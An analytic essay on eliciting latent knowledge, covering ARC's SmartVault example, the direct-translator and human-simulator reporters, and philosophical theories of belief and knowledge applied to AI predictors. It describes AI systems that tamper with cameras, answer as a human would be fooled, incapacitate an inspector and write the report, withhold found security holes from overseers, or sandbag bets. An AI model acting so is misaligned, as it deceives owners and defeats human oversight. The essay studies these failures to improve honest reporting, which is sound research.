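# Representationalist assumptions in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

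## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its questioners cannot check. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presented it as an open problem and supplied most of the vocabulary still used for it. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving it or understand much better what makes it difficult. Nearly five years later, researchers are still publishing papers on how to state the problem and how to build test cases for it.

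"Latent" means hidden, but the original statement of the problem doesn't specify from whom, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They take it to mean hidden from the party who asks the questions. The AI system may or may not be able to observe the hidden thing directly. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle became the first person to knowingly see it, through a telescope, in September 1846. An AI system might, like Galle, have an instrument that its developers lack. Or it might have the same data as they do and infer more from it, like a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator who can't interpret them.

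Machine learning can produce such knowledge as a by-product. In the abstract of a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the simple example of a model that learns to predict the next frame of a video. The model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in the video because these help with the prediction, even though it outputs only pictures.

### The SmartVault

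ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (moving parts, such as doors and locks, that might stop a thief). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to defeat a clever robbery, so the owner builds an AI system to do it.

The system's predictor is a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The planner searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. People judge which forecast videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The judges don't need to understand the actions. A plan might involve thousands of actuator movements that no human could follow, but a person can still look at the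 forecast video and see that the diamond is on its pedestal.

That convenience also causes the problem, because the judgments are about the video and the owner cares about the diamond. A plan can produce a video of a diamond on a pedestal by stopping the thief, by swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, or by feeding the camera a false picture while the thief walks out. The planner ranks plans by their forecasts, which give it no basis for ranking the first plan above the others. If tampering produces a good-looking video more reliably, the search will select tampering.

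Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to depend on them. They think that a sophisticated enough plan may defeat the extra sensors, and that it is dangerous in itself to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because a person is one more sensor. In the case that worries them most, the AI system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

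ARC's alternative is to ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, then, the argument goes, its computation must somehow have taken the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" (ARC attaches conditions to this word, discussed later). If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the judges could reject every plan for which the answer is "no", without understanding how the theft would have worked. This is a plain question about a physical object, and most of the discussion sticks to questions like it, where a wrong answer is unambiguously wrong. ARC calls this restricted version of the problem narrow ELK.

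### Two reporters that agree in training

The predictor outputs video, so developers need a way to get answers from its internal computation. ARC proposes adding a second output to the same network, the reporter, which reads that computation and answers questions in human language. Training the reporter requires questions with trustworthy answers. Developers could get these from easy scenarios, in which a weak AI controls the actuators and any tampering is obvious to a person watching. People label these scenarios, and the developers train the reporter until it reproduces the labels. They then hope that it will also answer correctly about plans too complicated for anyone to label. This hope is reasonable on its face, because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that into words.

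To see how it could fail, ARC assumes that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. It also gives the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables that point to it. Given the values of the observed variables, the net yields probabilities for all the others. For example, seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain, and then learning that the sprinkler was running lowers it.

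The predictor's Bayes net has one variable for the sequence of actions and two for the first and second parts of the video. The other variables lie between these and may be as low-level as the voltage on a wire or as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room. To forecast the video, the predictor fixes the actions and the first part, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs the second part. The human judges also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. They label a scenario by fixing the actions and both parts of the video and inferring the rest.

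No real network would be this tidy, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They want a training method that works however the predictor turns out, so they run their research as a game in which one side proposes methods and the other looks for a case where they fail. A simple case is enough to rule out a method. They also suspect that a messier predictor would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

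Now suppose that the predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The humans instead have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter searches the positions for the diamond, checks which human category its coordinates fall under, and sets the human variable accordingly. It does the equivalent for every other variable in the human net, then answers from the variables a person would have used. ARC calls this the direct translator, and it is the reporter everybody wants to obtain.

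A second reporter, the human simulator, takes the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part, and computes what a person who saw all this would conclude. It does not use the (x, y, z) variables.

The training data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *z* be the values of the predictor's internal variables, *v* the whole video and *a* the actions. The direct translator computes some function T(*z*). The human simulator computes H(*v*, *a*), where H is the inference that people perform. Every label is a value of H(*v*, *a*) because the labels came from people. The developers chose scenarios in which people get things right, so T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*) throughout the training set, and both reporters score perfectly.

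After training, the stronger planner produces a plan that ends with a fake on the pedestal and the diamond in a robber's pack. The coordinates in *z* place the diamond in the pack, so the direct translator answers that it has gone. The video *v* shows a diamond on the pedestal, so the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the reporter is a human simulator, the planner can satisfy both it and the judges by fooling people, so the reporter gives the owner no extra protection. Labelling mistakes make matters worse. If a human labeller gets an easy case wrong, the simulator copies the error and the translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator.

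One possible repair is to find labels that are better than an onlooker's judgment. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label the scenario with what really happened. This defeats the simulator just described, since the onlookers miss tricks that the operator knows about. But because the operator's trick is a human idea, a reporter that did the best possible inference with human concepts, checking for every software vulnerability a person could have thought of, would also match the operator's labels. It would fail later, on an attack that lies outside human understanding. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in transistors that no human knows about, under conditions that look innocuous. They also consider more elaborate ways of collecting data, and training penalties for reporters that are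 complex or slow. For each, they describe a predictor with which training could still favor a bad reporter, though they leave open that some clever dataset might give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed.

Friedl and colleagues have since formalized part of this. They model the training environment as a causal diagram and define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem doesn't establish that training will usually produce a simulator, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system instead of only grading its answers.

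Recent work mostly concerns language models. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find security holes in code and to withhold them when the overseer seems not to know the answer. These are "model organisms", deliberately flawed systems on which other researchers can test elicitation methods. The models had to resist questioning without losing the ability to find the holes, since otherwise there would be nothing left to elicit. Finke reports large gains in resistance over earlier attempts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also applies the translator and the simulator to language models. It explicitly states the underlying hypothesis that features inside the model track the truth while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can currently observe.

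### Three views of belief

That hypothesis is a claim about what it is for a machine to know something, and the Bayes net story assumes the same claim. In the story, the predictor's information about the diamond sits in particular variables, each with a definite meaning, which a reporter can translate rightly or wrongly. ARC was free to stipulate this for a test case, but it may not hold for trained networks in general. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net must correspond to reality somehow, or its forecasts would be bad, and that the human net corresponds to reality too. A correct translation would then go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human net. Friedl and colleagues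 also note that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and they use the word in its everyday sense.

Philosophers have argued for a long time about what a belief is, and three of their answers bear on ELK. Take a woman, Mia, who believes that there is beer in the fridge. (Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, uses beer in the fridge to compare the first two views.)

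Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal state with that content that plays the right role in thought and action. Suppose Mia believes there is beer in the fridge. On this view, her mind contains a representation that there is beer in the fridge, and when she wants one, she retrieves that representation, works out what to do, and walks to the kitchen.

Dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways typical of that belief. On this view, Mia's belief that there is beer in the fridge consists entirely of dispositions like going to the fridge if she wants a beer, answering "yes" if someone asks whether there is any, and being surprised to find none, regardless of what is in her head.

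According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. The best way to make sense of Mia's trips to the kitchen and her remarks about the evening is to assume she wants beer and believes there is some in the fridge, so on this view she has that belief.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, substantially revised 2023), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture. The disagreement can be narrower than it looks. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, allows that an internal representation might turn out to be present whenever somebody believes something, and denies only that the representation is what makes the state a belief.

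The three views tend to agree about people in ordinary cases, which is why Mia's case is straightforward, but they can disagree about machines. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that much of the classic literature would attribute beliefs to a thermostat or a chess computer only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view, or in a merely derivative sense. They add that large language models challenge that assumption, because their representations may be rich enough for them to qualify as believers under other theories.

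The SmartVault's predictor is an odder case than any of these. Defenders of the second and third views imagine an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. Its behaviour gives everyone ample reason to credit it with beliefs, though nobody knows what is inside its head. The predictor is nearly the reverse, since its developers can inspect every number in the network but all it does is forecast video. A reporter can be faithful to what the predictor believes only if there is some fact about what it believes, and the three views disagree about what that fact would be. Which of them does the problem require?

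## What "knows" means in the problem

ARC does not choose among these three views. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they introduce the problem, and they say they are not trying to define honesty. They see it as an advantage of their approach that researchers can start work without getting stuck on the nature of knowledge. But they still need the word to say whether a training method has succeeded.

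In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the goal more exactly. They start from an ordinary system trained to achieve a low loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs do. For the SmartVault's predictor, the loss would measure how far the forecast departs from what the camera later shows. A solution to ELK is a modified system, trained with a similar amount of computation, that can also answer questions in natural language. It has to run about as fast as the original and, when nobody asks it anything, achieve about the same loss. When somebody asks a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. A system with a human simulator as its reporter could meet every requirement but the last.

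### What a critic has to show

ARC rejects a method when somebody describes a case in which the reporter gives a bad answer despite knowing better. The critic has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies its terms. For example, a predictor understands "Is the diamond still in the room?" if it can predict what the owner would say when the diamond is in a visitor's pocket or has rolled under the pedestal.

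For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should concern something concrete, and the situation should be a central example of its kind. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a central example of robbery, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, is not. The owner only has to understand that the diamond is gone, not how it was stolen.

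For the third condition, Christiano and colleagues give a sign of knowing instead of a definition. A model most likely knows that its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that the event did not occur. In one of their examples, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. If the predictor forecasts the rip and the reporter answers that there is no screen, it is hard to avoid concluding that something in the system has taken the screen into account.

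The sign is less clear when the deception is perfect. If the fake diamond looks exactly like the real one on camera, the forecast is the same whether the real diamond stays or is replaced, so it doesn't show which of the two the predictor "had in mind". Christiano and colleagues describe a system that predicts a diamond on camera *because* it will replace the real one with a convincing fake, and they conclude that the system very likely understands that the diamond is gone. Their argument depends mostly on the word "because", which is a claim about how the predictor arrived at its forecast, and the forecast alone can't establish that claim.

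### Questions with a clear answer

Limiting ELK to plain questions removes many disputes about whether the model knew, though the limit is less simple than it sounds. In a second appendix, Christiano and colleagues say they mostly want to ask why things look fine. If the footage shows people living normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that people are living normal lives and a working camera recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. The reporter must not affirm the ordinary explanation when one of the others is true. It doesn't have to describe what happened, and ARC would accept the answer "it just happened by chance".

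On ARC's usage, a system can "know" the answer to a question about chairs even if it thinks very differently from us and has no variable for chairs. In one of ARC's border cases, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because for the questioner, its being the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone had secretly swapped it for a matching chair at 7:05, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the same chair had been there the whole time.

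Christiano and colleagues are less definite about concepts that are themselves mistaken. Suppose people think miasma (bad air) causes flu, and the AI models viruses. If ten guests at a party fall ill with flu, they would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to describe. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma. But they wouldn't accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample to a method, because the human concept isn't rich enough to support unambiguous claims. They call this a philosophical problem rather than a machine learning problem.

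### Seven marks of knowing

The appendix that states the goal also has a longer list of criteria. Suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal when in fact it isn't. Christiano and colleagues would take all of the following together as strong evidence that the system knew better:

- The question is unambiguously about something out in the world, here and in all the relevant training examples.
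- The given answer and the right answer are very different.
- The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The system understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It would also answer correctly in cases where people could work out the truth, if doing so lowered its loss.
- The thing matters to the loss, in that the best forecast would have been different if the thing had been different.
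- Some feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with the thing, and this correlation causes the system to achieve a lower loss.
- On this input in particular, the output gets a much lower loss in the real world than it would in some counterfactual world where the reporter's answer was the better one, and this is due to the same feature.

They do not present these as necessary conditions, and they say they don't know how to test whether the conditions hold in an arbitrary situation. Until somebody solves the problem, people have to judge whether a system knows something. They defend this by arguing that existing methods fail in cases where nobody seriously doubts that the system knew, so a dispute about whether it "really" knew would be a sign of progress.

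That seems right for rejecting a method, since one clear failure is enough. Accepting a method is harder, because someone would have to conclude that it has no failures left, including in cases where people disagree about whether the system knew. The informal marks may not be enough for that.

Even in the vault example, the predictor can fail the last mark for the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Suppose it has a group of internal values that track whether the stone on the pedestal is real. These values help it forecast other scenarios, because the owner might drop the stone on camera and a glass one would shatter. In this scenario, nobody touches the stone, so the forecast of a diamond on a pedestal would have been just as accurate if the diamond had been real.

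The system can meet the last mark on the question "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" If the thief still comes but nobody has tampered with the camera, the video shows the theft, and the forecast of an undisturbed room is badly wrong. Whether the system meets this mark therefore depends on the question and the chosen counterfactual, and Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual". This doesn't refute the marks, because none of them is necessary. But judging the purest cases of deception then relies on the intuition that the predictor must have known.

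### From information to knowledge

Saying that the information about the diamond is "in" the system could mean four things, and the argument for ELK is more convincing for some than for others.

On the weakest reading, the predictor knows whatever could be worked out from its input. Suppose the footage shows a sheet of paper on which the thief has written out the plan in a strong cipher. Given unlimited computation, someone could work out from the footage what will happen to the diamond, but nobody would say that the predictor knows the plan merely because it has received the footage. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that both the direct translator and the human simulator might be unable to read a ciphertext, because inferring the plain text would be prohibitively difficult.

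A stronger claim is that some internal state correlates with the diamond's location. Earlier the same year, the independent researcher Alex Flint had tried to find out what has to be added to a correlation to make it knowledge. In a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Flint asked what it means at the level of physics to say that knowledge is accumulating in some region of a closed system. In the comments under the first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint explained the practical motive. If a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology, Flint might want to switch it off, whether or not it ever acted on the model. Flint would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, although the videos would contain the data for building such a model. Questioning the machine might not help, because a deceptive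 one could lie, or even lose bets on purpose to seem less intelligent. So Flint wanted a definition that could be applied by inspecting the machine's internals, but accepted that this might be impossible.

Flint considered four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

On the simplest account, knowledge accumulates in a region that comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map resembles a coastline. It fails for a map that a computer stores as zeros and ones, and for the SmartVault's predictor, whose numbers look nothing like a vault.

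Mutual information avoids this difficulty. It measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, however the first encodes the second. In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. But almost everything has mutual information with almost everything else. Light bounces off people's surroundings onto a rock and alters electrons in its surface, so by this measure the rock accumulates a great deal of knowledge, and the walls of the vault likewise "know" where the diamond is.

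One could count as knowledge only states like a computer's bits, which follow predictable rules that we can use without tracking the underlying physics. That excludes the rock, but a video camera that never stops recording would then have far more knowledge than a person, who can build models from what they see and act on them.

The last definition ties knowledge to action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint imagines a go-kart that steers itself by estimating the shape of the next bend. As it enters a right-hand bend, we freeze the world, replace the bend with a left-hand one, and let the kart continue. It will do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, because it has already begun to commit to the right-hand one. The loss in performance measures how much the kart had learned about the track. A simpler kart, which drives straight ahead until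 it bumps into a wall, performs the same either way, so it has learned nothing. Adding a hard drive that records every sensor reading doesn't change the result. Flint counts this in the definition's favour, since a kart with such a drive was a counterexample to the previous definition.

The test fails when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nothing anyone does depends on the map, so by this definition nobody was accumulating knowledge. Flint finds that strange, since anyone boarding the ship could have watched the crew draw the map.

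A reader replied under the post that the ship and the data recorder should either both count as containing knowledge or both not. Someone could board the ship and read the map, but someone could also open up the kart and read the recordings, which would only take more computation. The reader suggested defining knowledge relative to an agent, so that a region holds knowledge about the coastline for a given navigator to the extent that the navigator can act on the coastline's shape by looking at the region instead of the coast. This handles both cases, but in ELK, if the predictor's states contained knowledge only relative to whoever reads them, it would be hard to say that a reporter had misread them. Flint, replying to a similar suggestion elsewhere, accepted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but still thought there should be an objective difference between an ordinary rock and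 an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe.

ARC's list, published later that year, handles most of these cases. The sixth mark requires a correlation that the system benefits from, which excludes the rock, the walls and the unused recordings. The seventh is much like the go-kart test, but for forecasting instead of driving. Both compare how well the system does in the real situation with how it would have done in a different one. The ship is still a problem. If the predictor registers a fact that never improves any forecast, it lacks the last two marks, and anyone who says it knows the fact has to rely on judgment. Flint's worry about the vacuum cleaner was about exactly this kind of knowledge, which the machine holds but doesn't use.

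Even a correlation that a system uses need not be a belief. A thermostat works because its metal strip bends with the temperature, yet most people hesitate to say that it believes the room is cold. ARC's requirement that the system understand the question excludes the thermostat, but it doesn't establish that the useful state is what the predictor itself takes to be true. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which a system's best guess differs from its data. A weather system answers questions from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". That reading is still in its input, and presumably somewhere in its computation, but a capable system will answer from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is. Finding out what the system believes about the wind therefore requires finding the conclusion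 it draws from this evidence rather than the gauge reading.

Philosophers usually take knowledge to require more than belief. The belief must also be true, and not just by luck. Suppose the predictor concludes that a thief will get in through the roof and take the diamond. In fact the lock on the roof holds, and an accomplice the predictor overlooked takes the diamond through the front door. The predictor rightly believed that the diamond would be gone, but most philosophers would deny that it knew this. ARC's requirement of a robust correlation helps to exclude such luck.

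### How much to ask for

A request to "report what you know" can be more or less demanding. In the weakest version, the predictor reports its beliefs in answer to questions people already know how to ask, and false answers are acceptable where it is mistaken. In a stronger version, it reports all the information it has, including things people could not understand without new concepts. In the strongest, it reports knowledge, with some assurance that its answers are true. That would require checking the predictor against the world, which begins to look like automating science rather than translating what a machine already thinks.

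Despite its title, the ELK report mostly has the modest goal of eliciting the predictor's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to teach people new concepts. They also accept that if a human operator fools the predictor, the direct translator will answer incorrectly too, since it is supposed to pass on the predictor's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues make this reading explicit by defining the problem as getting a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, and they separate honesty from truthfulness.

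ARC's formal goal is slightly different. It forbids only answers that the system "knows" to be worse, and in the seven marks the better answer has to be the right one. Suppose the diamond is gone and the predictor wrongly has it on the pedestal, but the reporter answers that it is gone. Friedl and colleagues would call this answer dishonest because it doesn't report the system's belief. By ARC's marks it isn't a failure, because the system could not have known that a false answer was better. The two versions agree about the case that matters most to the vault's owner, in which the predictor is right and the reporter is wrong, but they differ on whether the reporter has to repeat the predictor's errors.

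### The five assumptions

Christiano and colleagues rely on five assumptions about what goes on inside the predictor. They never set these out as a theory, and they commit to some more firmly than to others.

1. *An internal state carries the hidden fact.* If the predictor forecasts a normal-looking video because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, Christiano and colleagues hold that the tampering must be "reflected somehow" in the probabilities that it computes for its other variables. They say this outright about the Bayes net. About trained networks in general, they give the intuitive argument that the predictor couldn't otherwise have got the forecast right. The design of the reporter also depends on it, since the reporter has no other access to the facts.

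2. *That state is the predictor's own belief.* Here the reading is disputable. In favour of it, they describe the aim as getting an AI to "report what it knows", however training "shapes its mind internally". They also worry that with language models it will become increasingly unclear whether the models are using words to explain "their own beliefs" or to predict what a human would say. Against it, none of the seven marks mentions belief, and they note that once the owner has a truthful answer about the diamond, nothing else about the AI's mental state matters. One could therefore take ELK to ask only for some internal feature that tracks the diamond. But a predictor may also have states that track what the thief expects or what the owner will think, and if none of its states counts as its own view, it is unclear who "knows better" when the reporter answers wrongly.

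3. *The content of that state is fixed independently of any reporter.* The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training, and ARC nevertheless regards only one of them as reading the predictor correctly. The training labels can't be what makes it correct. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to one in which the aliens who simulate our universe hand us the code. They think that people who studied the code might hit upon the "true" correspondence between its parts and everyday reality, and that their understanding might then "click into place". People can only discover a correspondence that was already there. The quotation marks around "true" are theirs, though, and so is the admission that they can't say why the translating functions should exist.

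4. *The content can be put in human terms.* In the Bayes net story, each human variable is a function of the predictor's variables, as when the robber's pack corresponds to a range of coordinates. The commitment is limited, because narrow ELK covers only questions that already mean something to people, and the AI that thinks in fields can answer about the chair without having the concept. But the predictor still has to settle the answers to those questions. Christiano and colleagues consider it possible that the best model of the world would throw away familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber" altogether. What worries them most is a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's way of thinking is neither more detailed than ours nor more abstract, and people may not even recognize its parts as abstractions.

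5. *Only one translation is correct.* They write of "the" direct translator and believe that there should be some "correct" reporter. Taken literally, this is more than their formal goal requires. If two translations differed only over strawberries that a machine had assembled atom by atom, both could pass, since ARC does not expect a right answer to whether such a thing is really a strawberry. The goal needs something weaker, namely that no two equally good translations disagree about a plain question such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues leave room for even this to fail. If a method worked on their simple test cases, they write, they could look for one "where it wasn't even clear what the reporter should do".

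## Whether accurate prediction requires representing the hidden fact

The first of the five assumptions, that an internal state carries the hidden fact, rests on an argument from the predictor's success:

1. The predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it.
2. It could not do so without registering the tampering somewhere in its computation.
3. Therefore it registers the tampering somewhere in its computation.

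Christiano and colleagues stipulate the first premise. It requires the predictor to be accurate on more than old footage, because the planner searches for plans that score well, and some of these will be unlike anything in the training data. If the forecast for such a plan is wrong, an honest reporter can't fix the problem.

The second premise, that accurate prediction requires representing the hidden fact, is the doubtful one. In the Bayes net story it holds more or less by construction, since the net has variables for what happens between the action and the video. But Christiano and colleagues concede that a real predictor might use simple heuristics or correlations, or different kinds of models in different situations. A predictor that relies on a correlation between actions and videos can make the right forecast without representing what happens in between.

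### A forecast with no variable for tampering

Suppose the vault can take only two actions, *a* and *b*. A thief tampers with the camera with probability 0.9 after *a* and 0.1 after *b*. If there is tampering, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99. If there isn't, it shows one with probability 0.2, because the thief usually gets away with the diamond in plain view. A predictor with a variable for tampering would compute:

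- after *a*: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911
- after *b*: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.279

A second predictor stores only two numbers, 0.911 for *a* and 0.279 for *b*. It could get both from old footage by counting how often the video ended with a diamond on screen. The two predictors give identical forecasts and so have identical losses, but the second has no variable for tampering.

The first entry in the table does depend on the tampering, since it would have been lower if thieves tampered less often after *a*. But the table would contain the same entry for a vault where nobody can reach the camera and the lock holds 91.1 percent of the time, so a reporter that reads 0.911 can't distinguish a vault with a good lock from one with a compromised camera.

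The first predictor can compute the probability of tampering given that the camera shows a diamond. After *a*, this probability is 0.891/0.911, or about 0.98. After *b*, it is 0.099/0.279, or about 0.35. The owner wants these numbers, which can't be computed from the two table entries.

So the second premise is not true of every possible predictor, though it may be true of predictors that have to forecast much more than this.

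### More actions and more cameras

Suppose the vault has 1,000 possible actions and 50 cameras. A table of the probability that each camera shows a diamond after each action needs 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 entries. A model with a tampering variable needs the probability of tampering for each action, and the probabilities that each camera shows a diamond with and without tampering. That is 1,000 + (2 × 50) = 1,100 numbers, about 1/45 as many.

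The smaller model also needs less data to learn about a new action. Suppose the developers try a new action in the vault often enough to find that the first camera shows a diamond 91.1 percent of the time. If this camera behaves like the one above, the probability of tampering *t* satisfies 0.2 + 0.79*t* = 0.911, so *t* = 0.9. The model can then forecast the other 49 cameras without any of their footage for this action, while the table has no entries for them.

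The gap widens when the predictor has to forecast all the cameras together, as it would with real video. Suppose two cameras both behave like the one above. After *a*, each shows a diamond with probability 0.911, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 0.830 that both do. But tampering affects both cameras, so the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.886, assuming that nothing else links them. The model can calculate this from the numbers it already has. For 50 cameras, a table would need an entry for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, roughly a quadrillion, for every action.

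This is the best argument for the second premise, but the saving depends on the actions affecting the cameras only through a few common causes. If there are *k* kinds of tampering, each with its own effect on each camera, the model needs *k* numbers per action and *k* + 1 per camera, or 1,050*k* + 50 in all. With 10 kinds that is 10,550, still far fewer than the table's 50,000. With 48 kinds it is 50,450, so the table is smaller for forecasting cameras one at a time. There is little reason for a network to model in general terms a trick that works once, in one situation, and a powerful planner might find many such tricks.

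Even if a smaller model exists, training also may not find it. Training adjusts a network until its loss is low, and a network with billions of parameters has room for both memorized cases and general rules. The counting argument supports only the existence of some compact summary of the action that all the camera forecasts share. That summary could be about tampering or about something else that gives the same forecasts.

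### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to, say, an hour by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that starts with those three lines, and so on. The machine would seem as intelligent as anybody, but Block held that the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'. On this view, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

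A vault predictor could be built the same way, with an entry for every combination of earlier footage and action sequence. It would forecast tampered footage perfectly, but it would contain no state for a reporter to translate.

The obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. With 1,000 options at each of ten steps, there are 10³⁰ action sequences, without counting the possible footage. This didn't matter for Block's purposes, because a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence consists in. It does matter for ELK, because Christiano and colleagues want a method to work in every test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, and a complete table for a realistic vault is physically impossible. I think the objection is a good one against Block's machine in its pure form.

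The physical objection to lookup tables is weaker when the table is partial. A network could physically handle some common kinds of break-in through memorized associations and the rest through a model of the building. For a break-in handled by memorized associations, its forecast could be right even if nothing in the network represented the theft. By ARC's criteria, the reporter's wrong answer would then not count as a failure, because the network had no latent knowledge of the theft, even though the owner would still lose the diamond.

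### What the world-model theorems establish

Some recent theorems show that a system that does well enough across enough situations must have learned a model of its environment. This appears to close the gap between predicting accurately and representing the hidden fact.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the environment with a causal Bayes net. This is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes, so that it also gives the consequences of reaching in and changing a variable. An agent sees some of the variables and makes a decision, and its score depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem assumes that:

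- The decision doesn't affect the environment. This covers forecasting but excludes planning.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well after any "local intervention", a change to a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- The agent is told which change has occurred.

Given these assumptions, for almost all environments, one can reconstruct the whole causal net from an optimal agent's decisions, including every variable that influences the score, even those the agent never observes. If the agent scores within a small amount δ of the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

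The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's choice changes. In a version for the vault, the agent bets on whether the camera will show a diamond and gets a point if it is right, so it bets on a diamond whenever the probability of seeing one is above one half.

First, an experimenter ensures with probability *q* that the thief tampers, and otherwise overwrites the picture with an empty pedestal. The chance of a diamond in the picture is 0.99*q*, so the agent switches its bet at *q* ≈ 0.505, and an observer can recover the 0.99 by dividing 0.5 by 0.505. Next, the experimenter prevents tampering with probability *r* and otherwise overwrites the picture with a diamond. The agent switches at *r* = 0.625, so the chance of a diamond without tampering is 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. Finally, the experimenter lets action *a* run its course with probability *s* and otherwise overwrites the picture with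 an empty pedestal. The agent switches at *s* ≈ 0.549, so the chance of a diamond after *a* is 0.5/0.549 ≈ 0.911. Since 0.911 is 90 percent of the way from 0.2 to 0.99, the agent's bets imply that the probability of tampering after *a* is 0.9, even though no one asked the agent for that probability.

This result makes the strong assumptions that the agent bets correctly when someone forces or prevents tampering, and that its input specifies which of these has happened. The vault's predictor sees footage and actions, with no label for forced tampering. Anyone who could show that the predictor passed such a test would already have good evidence that it can tell whether tampering has occurred.

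The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has an internal state with the content "tampering, probability 0.9". Someone could write down the correct bet for each mixture, up to some level of precision, and store the list. The list would pass the test, and an observer could recover 0.9 from it by the procedure above, but no entry in it is about the probability of tampering after *a*. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and this is true of the list too. Friedl and colleagues adopt their definition of an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every change, and represent its beliefs as a causal model. This is a reasonable way to make ELK precise, but it takes the first assumption as given instead of supporting it.

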